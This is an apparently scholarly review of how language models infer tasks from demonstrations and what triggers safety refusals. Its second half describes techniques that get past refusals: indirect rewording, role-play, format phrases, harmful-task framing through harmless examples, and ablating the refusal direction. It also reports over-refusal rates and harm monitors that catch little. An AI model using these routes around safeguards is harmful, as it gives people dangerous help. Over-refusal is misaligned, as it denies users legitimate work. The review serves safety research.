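Pan and colleagues measured the two abilities separately on 16 classification datasets. They isolated recognition by using random labels. To isolate learning, they removed any wording that described the task and replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols, such as 0 and 1. They kept the mapping consistent within each prompt but reassigned the symbols for each new one.

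Even the smallest models showed recognition. With eight examples, a GPT-3 model of 350 million parameters scored about 10 points above chance. Larger models and longer prompts barely improved recognition, but they did improve learning. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model and the 66-billion-parameter OPT did as well with arbitrary symbols as with real labels. Most of the experiments by Min and colleagues used models of 13 billion parameters or fewer, which helps to explain why the relation between inputs and labels seemed to matter so little.

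Reversal is common enough in ordinary text that a model could probably recognise it. A relation with no familiar name would have to be learned from the examples, and larger models are better at that. But Pan and colleagues acknowledge that what they call learning may be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model matches an abstract pattern to a concept from its training.

### Rules that models apply but misstate

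A model that applies a relation correctly may still be unable to state it. Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, examined this with artificial rules whose parts they could check one at a time. Each example described an object by seven or eight attributes, rated low, medium or high, and its label depended on at most four of them. For instance, one rule might require the second attribute to be high and the fifth to be low or medium, while another might require only one of several such conditions to hold. Each prompt contained 100 or 200 labelled examples, and the researchers verified that these were enough to identify a single rule, so wrong answers could not be attributed to ambiguous evidence.

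Four instruction-tuned models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, labelled 67% to 83% of new cases correctly, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers asked the models to state the rule and applied the stated rules to the same cases, only 50% to 63% of the labels were correct. No model ever named exactly the relevant attributes. On average, the models listed 6.6 to 7.5 as relevant, nearly all of the attributes.

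The irrelevant attributes correspond to content here, and the models failed to leave them out when they described the rule. For rules that joined their conditions with "and" or "or", supplying the right attributes and their permitted values raised the share of rules recovered in full from 6% or less to between 81% and 100%. But adding one unnecessary value to each condition lowered that share again, in one case from 81% to zero.

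The models' own predictions were far from perfect, so these results don't prove that they had inferred the right rule and merely described it badly. Fine-tuning can also narrow the gap. After training on both tasks, a model with only 7 billion parameters recovered 97% of one family of rules and predicted 98% of new cases correctly. Without such training, a model's account of the rule it inferred from the shop and soup examples is weak evidence of what it will do with a red light.

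### Moving a task without its examples

A more direct approach is to look for the task in the network's internal activity. A transformer processes text in layers, and at every layer it holds a long list of numbers for each token, known as the hidden state. Hendel, Geva and Globerson, who introduced task vectors in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found that some of these hidden states carry enough information about a task to replace the demonstrations. The procedure is as follows:

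1. Give the model a prompt such as "hot → cold, up → down, day → night", followed by another word and an arrow. Record the hidden state at the last arrow, at a layer near the middle of the network.
2. Start a new prompt that contains no demonstrations, only "big →".
3. When the model reaches the same layer, overwrite the hidden state at the arrow with the recorded one, and let the remaining layers run as usual.

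If the model now answers "small", the recorded state has supplied the task. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, explain that the first prompt ends with a dummy word so that the recorded state doesn't depend on the word the model must later respond to. They choose the layer by trying several on a separate set of questions.

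Todd and colleagues developed a variant called the function vector. In each layer, attention consists of many heads that work in parallel. A function vector combines the outputs of a few heads that matter for the task. As Yanaka and Yamamoto write it,

$$v = \sum_{(\ell, j) \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}_{\ell, j}, \qquad h' = h + v,$$

where $\bar{a}_{\ell,j}$ is the average output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$ over many prompts for the same task, $\mathcal{A}$ is the chosen set of heads, and $h$ is a hidden state in the new prompt. To choose the heads, researchers break the relation in a prompt and see which heads can restore the right answer. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, give the example of a prompt that pairs "house" with "cold" and "eagle" with "small", which leaves no opposites to infer. They insert one head's average output from intact prompts and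 measure how far the probability of the correct antonym rises.

These transplants often work well. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on tasks that included factual knowledge, translation and grammar. The model averaged about 10% accuracy without demonstrations, 72% with a task vector, and 82% with four demonstrations. This is strong evidence that a task can be separated from the words that conveyed it, because the new prompt contains none of those words.

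Reversing a whole sentence is harder than finding an antonym, and Yanaka and Yamamoto's results suggest that some of the skills it requires transfer less well than others. They tested GPT-J-6B and Qwen3-4B on three tasks: giving antonyms, finding the negating word in a sentence, and finding the part of the sentence that the word negates. On the cases that a model had answered correctly with ten demonstrations, vectors alone restored roughly 80% to 90% accuracy for finding the negating word, and did similarly well for antonyms. For finding the negated part, they restored between 0% and 50%, depending on the model and the answer format.

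A model that reverses "Drivers must stop at a red light" by replacing a word with its opposite may therefore rely on a compact, portable representation of opposites. If it negates the sentence instead, there is much weaker evidence that it relies on a portable representation of what the negation covers. However, the experiments asked models to analyse negation in existing sentences, and producing a negated sentence could use other abilities.

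### Recognition heads and learning heads

Task vectors show that a representation of the task works, but not how it works. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) traced task recognition and task learning to different attention heads by examining the geometry of the heads' outputs.

To choose its next token, a model compares its final hidden state with a vector for every token in its vocabulary. Take a sentiment task with the labels "positive" and "negative". The vectors for these two words span a plane in a space of several thousand dimensions. A head with output $a$ can affect the answer in two ways, which the following scores measure:

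$$\text{recognition} = \lVert \mathrm{Proj}\, a \rVert, \qquad \text{learning} = \frac{a^\top (w_{\text{correct}} - w_{\text{wrong}})}{\lVert \mathrm{Proj}\, a \rVert}.$$

Here $\mathrm{Proj}$ keeps only the part of the output that lies in the plane, and $w$ is the vector of a label. A head with a high recognition score moves the hidden state towards the plane, so the model answers with one of the labels rather than an unrelated word. A head with a high learning score rotates the state within the plane, away from the wrong label and towards the right one. For tasks with more than two labels, the plane becomes a larger subspace, and the learning score averages over the wrong labels.

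Disabling heads confirmed that the recognition heads and learning heads do different jobs. Nearly all of Llama3-8B's answers were normally among the permitted labels, but that share fell to about 20% when the researchers disabled the 3% of heads with the highest recognition scores. Disabling the top learning heads lowered it by only about 10 points but cut accuracy by about 30, so the model still usually gave a permitted label but chose the right one much less often. When the researchers scrambled the letters of the example texts, which left no mapping to learn, disabling the learning heads made almost no difference.

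The recognition heads were mostly the same across all seven datasets, whereas the learning heads varied widely between datasets. This complicates the idea that the task is separate from the content of the examples, because the heads that carry the relation between input and output seem to depend more on that content. Learning heads may also matter more for a task like reversal, which has no fixed list of answers. When the task was to write a film review with a given sentiment, vectors built from learning heads improved the results more than those from recognition heads, though the recognition heads gave more useful vectors on the classification tasks.

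Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found a similar split in tiny two-layer networks. They trained the networks on sequences from random processes with ten states, where the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Networks trained on few processes learned to identify which one had produced a sequence, and then used transition probabilities stored in their weights. Networks trained on many processes learned to check what had followed earlier occurrences of the current state in the same sequence. Separate circuits carried out the two strategies.

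Only the first circuit built a compact summary of the process for later layers to use, while the second predicted directly from the sequence. If large models behave similarly, a familiar task such as reversal should leave a summary that researchers can extract, but an unfamiliar one may be inseparable from its examples. The division may not be this clean, since Gibson and colleagues also show that a circuit of the first type can generalise to new processes under some conditions.

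### Analogy and abstract variables

In Gentner's theory of structure mapping (1983), an analogy matches the relations in two situations, even if the things related are quite different. When a teacher compares an atom to the solar system, the electrons correspond to the planets because both revolve around something at the centre. The sun's heat and colour have no counterpart in the atom, so they are not part of the analogy. "Hot → cold" and "big → small" are analogous in the same sense because the words in each pair are opposites. A reversed statement about a shop and a reversed rule about a red light are also analogous.

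To use an analogy of this kind, a system must represent a place in a relation separately from whatever fills it, as algebra does with variables. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found something close to variables in Llama3-70B. Critics of neural networks have long argued that such networks would need a built-in mechanism for this, but Llama3-70B was not designed with one.

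Their task uses two patterns, ABA and ABB. A prompt might contain "lamp fig lamp" and "cup rain cup", followed by the unfinished "stone door". The correct continuation is "stone". The researchers picked the words at random, so nothing about their meanings could help, yet the model answered correctly 95% of the time after just two examples. The researchers identified three stages:

- In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the words within each example. The second "lamp" matches the first, so the heads mark it as another instance of A. They do the same for "cup".
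- In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads continue the pattern over these variables. The earlier examples both ended in A, so the next item should also be A.
- In the late layers, retrieval heads turn the variable back into a word. In the unfinished example A stands for "stone", so the model writes "stone".

To test this account, the researchers built pairs of prompts in which the same word played role A in one and role B in the other. When they copied the output of the relevant early or middle heads from one prompt to the other, the model's answer shifted as if the word's role had changed. They also disabled the highest-scoring heads of each type in turn, and the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. Disabling low-scoring heads in the same layers had a comparable effect only when almost all of them were disabled.

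The result is also relevant to the gradient-descent account of in-context learning, in which a demonstration's influence depends on how similar its input is to the query. "Lamp" and "stone" are not usefully similar in meaning, and none of the earlier outputs is the right answer. The account could still hold, but only if the relevant similarity is between the words' roles.

Reversal requires more than the ABA task, where the answer "stone" is already in the prompt and the final stage only has to copy it. To turn "open" into "closed", a model has to use the word's meaning. The two tasks may still share the middle stage, because the symbolic induction heads are largely the same heads that produce function vectors (the two scores have a correlation of 0.82), and function vectors exist for antonyms. But the study did not trace how the model handles opposites.

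The variables weren't perfectly abstract either, because the outputs of the early and middle heads still contained some information about the particular words in the prompt. Yang, Campbell and colleagues suggest that this could explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others. A model might therefore infer reversal from examples about shops and soup but apply it less reliably to a very different subject, such as traffic law.

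### When the format comes along

A model's representation of a relation can be independent of particular words and still depend on how the prompt presents the relation. Opiełka and colleagues tested this with seven relations, including opposites, synonyms and past tenses, presenting each as English pairs, pairs involving French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions. If function vectors represented only the relation, changing the format would change them little.

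The prompt format made a large difference. Two vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal, meaning they pointed in almost unrelated directions, when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. The researchers then selected heads a second way, by looking for those whose outputs were alike whenever the relation was the same, whatever the format. They called the sum of those outputs a concept vector. In each of the four models, the top 20 heads from the two methods had at most four in common.

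One test used a prompt that mixed antonyms with translation into French and ended with the word "salty". Without intervention, Llama-3.1-70B favoured the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. Adding a function vector from English antonyms raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. A vector from French antonyms raised French words instead, and one from multiple-choice questions mostly raised the opening bracket that comes before an option. Concept vectors raised "sweet" by 35 to 54 points, whichever format they came from.

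The model contains a fairly abstract representation of opposites, but other representations influence its answers more. In the experiments, concept vectors usually had smaller effects than function vectors from the matching format, and they did very little in prompts without demonstrations. For the running example, this suggests that demonstrations written as pairs of statements would have more effect on a road-safety rule in the same layout than on a multiple-choice question about road safety.

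### What a single vector cannot hold

Dong and colleagues explain both the success and the limits of task vectors with one conjecture, that an inserted vector acts like a single demonstration blended from the original ones. In a simplified transformer, one demonstration can only produce a linear rule of the form $W = uv^\top$, where $u$ and $v$ are vectors. Suppose such a rule has to work in both directions, turning $x$ into $y$ and $y$ back into $x$. Whatever the input, the output $u(v^\top x)$ is a multiple of $u$, so $x$ and $y$ must both be multiples of $u$. Then $y = cx$ for some number $c$, and applying the rule twice gives

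$$x = Wy = c\,Wx = c^2 x.$$

So $c$ is 1 or −1. A single vector can express a two-way task only if the output equals the input or its negative.

The researchers tested the prediction on Llama-7B by combining tasks with their inverses. For example, they mixed demonstrations that turned lower-case letters into capitals with others that did the opposite. The table gives the model's accuracy.

| Task | Vector, first direction | Vector, second direction | Vector, both directions mixed | Demonstrations, both directions mixed |
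|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case and capitals | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| English and French | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Singular and plural | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Copying a letter | – | – | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Antonyms | – | – | 0.73 | 0.83 |

Vectors worked well for each direction alone but mostly failed when the model had to tell the two directions apart. Copying and antonyms were the exceptions, as predicted. The model did better on every mixed task when the prompt contained the demonstrations themselves, so the main weakness is in the vector rather than in the model's ability to infer the task.

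Reversal is thus unusually easy to extract. "Reverse unless dangerous" may be harder, because it treats two kinds of input differently, as the letter-case task does. A single vector extracted from harmless demonstrations could look like plain reversal, even if the model would have made the exception with the full prompt. This is only a possibility, because none of the two-way tasks in the experiment included a safety exception.

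The position a vector is taken from also matters. Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind extracted hidden states from different points in question-and-answer prompts. In Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, generally only states from the colon just before an answer could transfer the task. States from most other positions had almost no effect in a new prompt, although a simple classifier could identify the task from them with near-perfect accuracy. A state can therefore contain enough information to identify the task without being able to make a model perform it.

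More examples produced better vectors for 12 of the 14 simple tasks. The exceptions involved counting, such as how many words in a short list name a colour. On those tasks, even after 32 examples, a vector recovered less than half of the accuracy that the examples gave. When the examples called for several operations in a row, the vector usually supported only the first. Li and colleagues changed one layer at one position at a time, and this method may have failed to capture these tasks because their representations are spread more widely.

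### Between domains of identical form

Most of the vector experiments use only one kind of material, such as English adjectives. A stricter test is whether an operation from one domain works in another with the same structure. Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, used the numbers 0 to 15 and the letters a to p, which both form cycles of 16 items that one can step through forwards or backwards.

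Shan recorded how the hidden state of Qwen2.5-7B changed when the task for the number 3 switched from "next" to "previous". If stepping backwards is the same operation for numbers and letters, adding that change to the hidden state while the model works out the letter after "i" should make it favour "h" over "j". Shan chose 36 combinations of wording, domains and operations before testing them in two separate rounds.

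Only one combination passed both, the switch from "next" to "previous" between numbers and letters. The model moved about 55% of the way from one answer to the other, but a control that used the wrong operation moved it about 29% of the way, so roughly half of the effect was not specific to the operation. Not all of the 35 combinations that failed were fair tests of transfer, because a fair test required the model to perform the underlying tasks reliably. Only 12 combinations met that standard in the first round and six in the second. The study, by one researcher on one fairly small model, offers modest support for transfer in a single case and little evidence of how common it is.

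### From capability to harm

A capable model will probably apply reversal to a road rule even when the examples are about shops and soup. Antonym vectors work on new words, and Llama3-70B can complete a pattern over words that are not normally associated. Both results suggest that demonstrations can influence queries with different wording. The evidence is weaker for relations that need several steps, for whole sentences and for changes of format.

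The inferred task can be only partly separated from the content of the examples, and it is uncertain how the remaining traces of content would affect a model. Examples about shops and soup might make the task seem to belong to everyday small talk, so the model would be less likely to apply it to a traffic rule. They might equally make the model more likely to do so, by making the whole prompt look like a harmless exercise.

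These experiments also don't test the conflict between completing an inferred task and avoiding harm, which makes the running example a safety problem. Turning "salty" into "sweet" is harmless, so a model that has inferred the relation has no reason to refuse. Whether a model with safety training would refuse to reverse the rule about red lights depends on what triggers the refusals it learned.

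## What does safety training teach a model to respond to?

The prompt about the shop, the soup and the red light contains no alarming words. A model that refuses requests because they sound harmful would have no reason to refuse it, but one that refuses because an answer could cause harm might notice that the reversed rule is dangerous. Safety training doesn't clearly favour either policy, because most of the requests that models learn to refuse both sound harmful and would lead to harm if answered. Like the demonstrations of reversal, nearly all of the training examples fit two different rules.

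### Separating wording from outcome

*Read the Scene, Not the Script* (Wu, Quan and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Consequence-Blindness Benchmark (CB-Bench) to tell the two policies apart. Each of its 600 requests consists of a background sentence and a question. The background sounds either risky or neutral, and answering the question would be either harmful or harmless. GPT-4o drafted the requests, and the researchers filtered them by hand into 150 groups that each cover all four combinations.

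In two of the combinations, the wording sounds safer or riskier than the outcome is. A model that responds to wording will give an unsafe answer to a harmful question that follows a neutral background. It will also refuse a harmless question that follows a risky background, which is called over-refusal. A familiar example is a model that won't explain how to "kill" a Python process, which only means stopping a program.

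Across 12 open models, the rate of unsafe answers ranged from 17% to 84%, and the rate of over-refusal from 5% to 65%. The table shows seven of them.

| Model | Unsafe answers (neutral wording, harmful outcome) | Over-refusal (risky wording, harmless outcome) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 17% | 46% |
| Llama-3-8B | 18% | 65% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 18% | 57% |
| Qwen3-30B, standard version | 20% | 38% |
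| Gemma-3-12B | 69% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 78% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 84% | 9% |

A model would make both errors almost every time if it judged only by wording, and neither if it judged only by outcomes. All 12 models fall in between. Wu and colleagues conclude that models rely too much on wording and reason too little about consequences.

The table supports this conclusion less firmly than it seems to, because the two rates partly reflect how readily a model refuses in general. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B gave the most unsafe answers but seldom over-refused, and a model that answered almost everything, whatever the wording, would show the same pattern. Experiments that vary a request's wording while keeping its aim fixed give better evidence about the effect of wording.

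### Changing only the wording

In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) prepared blunt, direct and indirect versions of 647 harmful requests from three public collections. Language models and human annotators checked that the versions of each request had the same aim. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, answered 12 of the requests (2%) in blunt form, 71 (11%) in direct form and 340 (53%) in indirect form.

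Karne had two automatic graders compare the answers with the original aim, to check whether the indirect requests were just milder ones that the model would be right to answer. The model refused 344 requests when they were put bluntly but answered them when they were softened. For 297 of these (86%), both graders found at least one harmful answer. These figures count a request as answered if the model complied in any of eight attempts, so they overstate how often a single attempt would get an answer.

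A larger comparison is more reassuring about what models do when they fail to refuse. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested 15 open models on 2,248 requests with misleading wording. The harmful requests sounded more innocent than they were, and many of the harmless ones sounded alarming. The typical model refused only 32% of the harmful requests, but the researchers detected refusals by searching for stock phrases. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful requests that this method had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals that the method missed.

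*Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (2026), a paper on child safety, reports that adding a single harm-associated word to a seemingly innocent request made most of the six models it studied behave more safely. The added word may also change what the request means, so the improvement may not be purely a reaction to vocabulary.

Some phrases affect whether a model refuses a request without making the request seem more or less harmful. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues at MIT studied phrases that specify a format, such as "create a list of", in *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025). They removed these phrases from 2,134 harmful requests in seven benchmarks, leaving only the harmful subject. Of 36 models, 32 gave more unsafe answers to the full requests than to the bare subjects. One weakness of this comparison is that a bare subject isn't clearly a request, so a model might respond with a definition or a question.

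Xiao and colleagues avoid this problem in their second experiment, where they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 harmless instructions. When the instructions asked for lists, the model became more willing to comply with harmful requests for lists, and the same happened with poems. They suggest that the model had learned to associate the format with harmless intentions. The harmless examples weakened refusals here, but by changing the model's weights rather than through its prompt.

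### How refusals attach to harmless features

The data is part of the explanation. Researchers use AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests, to test models and build harm detectors. Both contain many trigger words, which are words with openly bad connotations, such as "steal". A model can learn to refuse such requests by reacting to the trigger words, or even to harmless details that happen to appear with them.

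Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested this by training models to refuse harmful requests and then giving them harmless versions of the same requests. A request about stealing documents from an office filing cabinet, for example, became one about retrieving them legally. The main test used a version of Llama 3 that almost never refused. Before training, it refused 4% of the harmless versions. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. When the training also included ordinary requests with helpful answers, it refused 71%. The researchers then rewrote the harmless versions to resemble the training requests less and less, and the 71% rate fell to 45%.

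The decline suggests that the model had learned to refuse in response to details such as offices and filing cabinets. But the training was crude. In a related run that included ordinary helpful answers, the model refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems, which have little to do with burglary. Commercial safety training avoids failures this severe, so the experiment shows how refusals can spread to harmless features but doesn't measure how far they have spread in deployed models.

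*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) explains why refusals spread to harmless prompts. Each training step on one prompt also changes the model's behaviour on other prompts, especially those the network processes similarly. Throughout safety training, the network processed toxic prompts much like harmless prompts that sounded toxic, so teaching the model to refuse the toxic prompts also made it more likely to refuse the harmless ones. The wording of the training answers may matter too. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that formulaic openings can make a model more sensitive to superficial cues, even when those openings aren't refusals.

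Models do respond to harm as well as wording, but much less reliably when a request doesn't sound harmful. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) tested small open models, varying harm and alarming vocabulary independently. Refusal followed harm more than vocabulary, although alarming words caused some refusals of harmless requests. In the tests by Mishra and colleagues, where both harmful and harmless requests had misleading wording, the typical model refused 32% of the harmful requests but fewer than 5% of the harmless ones.

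### Requests with the same meaning in different forms

A request can also change its form while its meaning stays the same. Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, propose that a safe answer to one form of a request should guarantee a safe answer to every form with the same meaning. Suppose that $M$ pairs inputs that are equivalent in meaning and in harmfulness, such as an English instruction and its translation. A model $f$ is safe with respect to $M$ if, for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$ that $M$ pairs,

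$$f(x) \text{ is safe} \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') \text{ is safe}.$$

A model achieves structural safety generalisation when this holds for every reasonable pairing. "Structure" here means the form of a request, such as its language or the number of messages it takes up, and is different from task structure.

To test the property, Broomfield and colleagues wrote 4,136 harmful instructions in six forms each, varying the language setting and whether the text arrived in one message or several. They put another 500 instructions into 13 forms that mixed text and images. Safety differed between equivalent forms when they compared one message with several, text with images, and widely used languages with rarer ones. The models date from 2023 and 2024 (GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, Claude 3 and 3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5), so the size of the differences may be a poor guide to current systems.

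The researchers build on an earlier explanation that safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than pretraining. A model can therefore understand requests in forms it never learned to refuse, and demonstrations could be one such form. A prompt that conveys reversal through examples about shops and soup means roughly the same as an instruction to write the opposite of the road-safety rule. If a model refused the instruction but completed the pattern, it would lack structural safety generalisation.

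But the definition requires only consistency. A model would satisfy it by treating both prompts as word games and answering both, even if a learner driver then read the result. Testing demonstrations for structural safety therefore requires a plain version of the task that the model refuses.

### Harmful material inside harmless tasks

Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* that models often aren't cautious with documents full of alarming text, as they would be if they simply reacted to such text. The researchers argue that models have learned to refuse harmful tasks but overlook harmful material that a user supplies for a harmless task.

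Researchers paired 1,357 harmful texts, in ten categories, with nine harmless tasks such as translating, polishing and summarising, and tested the prompts on nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Translation was among the worst cases, with harmful responses to 51% of the texts on average. Across the nine tasks, Qwen3 averaged about four harmful responses per text, while Llama 3 averaged 0.18.

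Some of these responses may not be failures, although Chu and colleagues compare models to human translators, whose professional code requires them to refuse material that could harm the public. A court or a team of content moderators might need an accurate translation of an extremist text, and the user who supplies a text already has it. The measurement also makes high rates likely for translation, because the same moderation software selected the harmful texts and judged the responses. It will tend to flag a faithful translation of a text it has already flagged.

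Whether this study conflicts with CB-Bench depends on how each divides a prompt. Chu and colleagues define the task as what the user asks for, judged apart from any supplied material, and the content as that material. CB-Bench prompts have no supplied material. Their background sentence controls how the request sounds, and their question determines both what the user wants and what an answer would lead to. In a prompt that uses demonstrations, by contrast, the user doesn't have to state the task.

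The two sets of findings are compatible if refusal depends mainly on whether the user's own request looks harmful. In that case, a model would refuse an innocent question about killing a computer process, answer a harmful question phrased in neutral language, and translate a harmful document because a request for translation looks innocent. The findings would conflict if refusal depended on alarming words anywhere in the prompt, since models often translate openly harmful texts. The next table compares these three cases with the running example.

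| Case | How the request looks | Supplied material | Effect of the output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-Bench, risky wording | Risky | None | Harmless | Models refuse 5% to 65% |
| CB-Bench, neutral wording | Neutral | None | Harmful | Models answer 17% to 84% |
| Translation in the study by Chu and colleagues | Harmless | Harmful text | Harmful | Harmful response to 51% on average |
| Reversed road-safety rule | Unstated, shown by examples | Harmless rule | Potentially harmful | No measurement |

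The reversal example is harder than the translation test in one respect. A model translating a harmful document could react to the text it is given, but with the road-safety rule, there is no harmful text until the model writes it.

### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Behaviour alone can't show whether a model fails to notice harm or notices it and answers anyway. Researchers have therefore looked for both steps in the network's hidden states. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) started with a simple subtraction. If $H$ is a set of harmful requests, $B$ a set of harmless ones and $h(x)$ the hidden state for request $x$ at a chosen layer and position, then

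$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x).$$

The vector $r$ is the refusal direction. When the researchers removed this component from chat models' activations, the models stopped refusing many harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones.

Later work has complicated the idea of a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, though adding them to the activations had similar effects. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that the direction for refusing harmful requests is much the same across tasks, whereas the hidden states of wrongly refused requests overlap with those of requests the model answers. Over-refusal may therefore involve more than the model applying its ordinary refusal mechanism to a harmless request.

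The subtraction compares harmful requests with harmless ones, so it could capture either the recognition of harm or the decision to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by reading the hidden state at different positions. They found a harmfulness direction at the last word of the request and a direction associated with refusal at the end of the fixed text that precedes the reply. Adding the harmfulness direction could lead models to interpret harmless instructions as harmful, while adding the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without changing the model's judgement of harm.

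Mishra and colleagues checked the separation by looking at requests on which two models disagree. Let $\pi_{AB}$ be the probability that model $A$'s harm score is higher for a request that only $A$ refused than for one that only $B$ refused, and let $\pi_{BA}$ be the same quantity with the models swapped. They then calculated

$$\Pi_{AB} = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1.$$

If the two models assign identical scores, $\Pi_{AB}$ is zero, because whatever raises the first probability lowers the second by the same amount. It is positive if each model's score follows its own refusals. The typical value was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply. Using a model's own probability of beginning with a refusal as the score gave about 0.45. The score at the end of the request therefore has little to do with whether a particular model will refuse.

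The earlier reading is not necessarily a good measure of harm. On requests with misleading wording, a detector based on the harmfulness direction ranked a harmful request above a harmless one 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used only word frequencies reached 75%. More elaborate readings of the hidden state reached 81%, about the same as the best classifiers that used only the text. *False Sense of Security* (2025) likewise found that detectors trained on internal activity learn trigger words and typical patterns of instruction.

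Other studies are more favourable. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that simple methods can separate harmful from harmless requests in the hidden states of 12 models. *AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor that learned from openly harmful text and transferred to implicitly harmful dialogue, beating the best existing filters by three to four percentage points on a standard ranking measure. So hidden states contain information about harm, but it is often hard to tell how much of it goes beyond vocabulary.

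### Where the link breaks

A model can fail to refuse because its harm signal is weak to begin with. Karne measured this signal in Gemma-4-31B in standard deviations above the average for harmless requests. Requests the model refused scored between 3.1 and 4.9, depending on how blunt they were, while requests it answered scored between 1.2 and 1.5. For requests the model refused in direct form but answered in indirect form, the indirect wording lowered the signal by 2.4, even though the aim was the same.

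The signal can also be strong and still have too little influence on the reply. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, examined harmful requests inside role-play, using three families of models. They compared the difference between harmful and harmless requests in their usual form, $r$, with the same difference inside the role-play, $\delta$. Their measure is essentially

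$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2},$$

which is near 1 if the difference keeps its strength and near 0 if it disappears. When role-play overcame a refusal, the difference remained strong at the request but weakened where the reply begins. Reversing some of the internal changes restored refusal, so the weakening was probably a cause of the failure. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found a related gap in conversations that spread a request over several turns, in which harm remained easier to detect than refusal.

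*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extended the measurements to the reply. In some cases the harm signal was weak while the model processed the prompt but appeared once it was writing a harmful answer. By then, the model usually continued the answer. The paper also found the same arrangement of harm and refusal directions in five model families.

The division may also exist between early and late layers of the network. In *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, Ganguli and Moraffah (2026) replaced parts of a model's activity on a harmful prompt with the corresponding activity on a harmless one. They concluded that early layers detect the harm and late layers determine whether the model refuses or produces harmful text. Their models had at most 7 billion parameters, and some had never been trained to follow instructions, so the pattern may not result from safety training.

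### Would an inferred task register as harmful?

These two kinds of failure matter differently for the three things that harmless demonstrations might carry: a habit of complying, a persona, or a reversal. A test of the habit of complying uses an openly harmful query, so even a model that responds to wording has a cue to refuse. With a persona or a reversal, the whole prompt can sound harmless, so such a model may have no cue.

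To detect the danger of the reversed road-safety rule before answering, a model would have to represent the task, combine it with the query and assess the outcome. The first step is plausible because work on task vectors found a usable representation of the task just before the answer, which is also where signals of refusal are strongest. But the harm signal at the end of the road-safety rule might reflect only the rule as written, which reads as good advice. No published study appears to have measured the harm signal for a task inferred from demonstrations.

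The closest experiments test harm that a text implies without stating. Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, attached reasons to ordinary kitchen tasks for a robot, such as putting food in a bowl. Some of the reasons only implied that the user wanted to hurt a person or an animal. Three text filters flagged at most 6% of these instructions, although human annotators recognised the harmful intent in 82%. The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the hidden states of the language models underlying the robots' controllers, and these separated the harmful instructions from harmless ones almost perfectly. But a classifier that only counted words did nearly as well, scoring 0.97 where 1 is perfect. The vocabulary of the instructions could therefore account for most of the result, and a list of reversed statements has no such vocabulary.

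Kwon also ran an exploratory test, with 24 cases and one small model, of refusals that depend on inferring the user's intent. As with openly harmful requests, the model could represent the harm and still fail to refuse. The sample is too small to settle much, and inferring a user's intent is different from inferring a relation between inputs and outputs.

A researcher with access to an open model could measure the missing quantity directly. Let $s(D, q)$ be the harm signal just before the answer to query $q$ after demonstrations $D$. The demonstrations could show either reversal ($R$) or copying ($C$) with the same inputs, and the query could be the road-safety rule ($q$) or a trivial statement ($q_0$). The relevant comparison is

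$$\big[s(R, q) - s(C, q)\big] - \big[s(R, q_0) - s(C, q_0)\big].$$

The first bracket measures how much reversal raises the signal for the road-safety rule. Subtracting the second removes any effect that reversal has on queries in general, for instance because its demonstrations contain different words. A clearly positive result would suggest that the model detects the danger of applying this task to this query.

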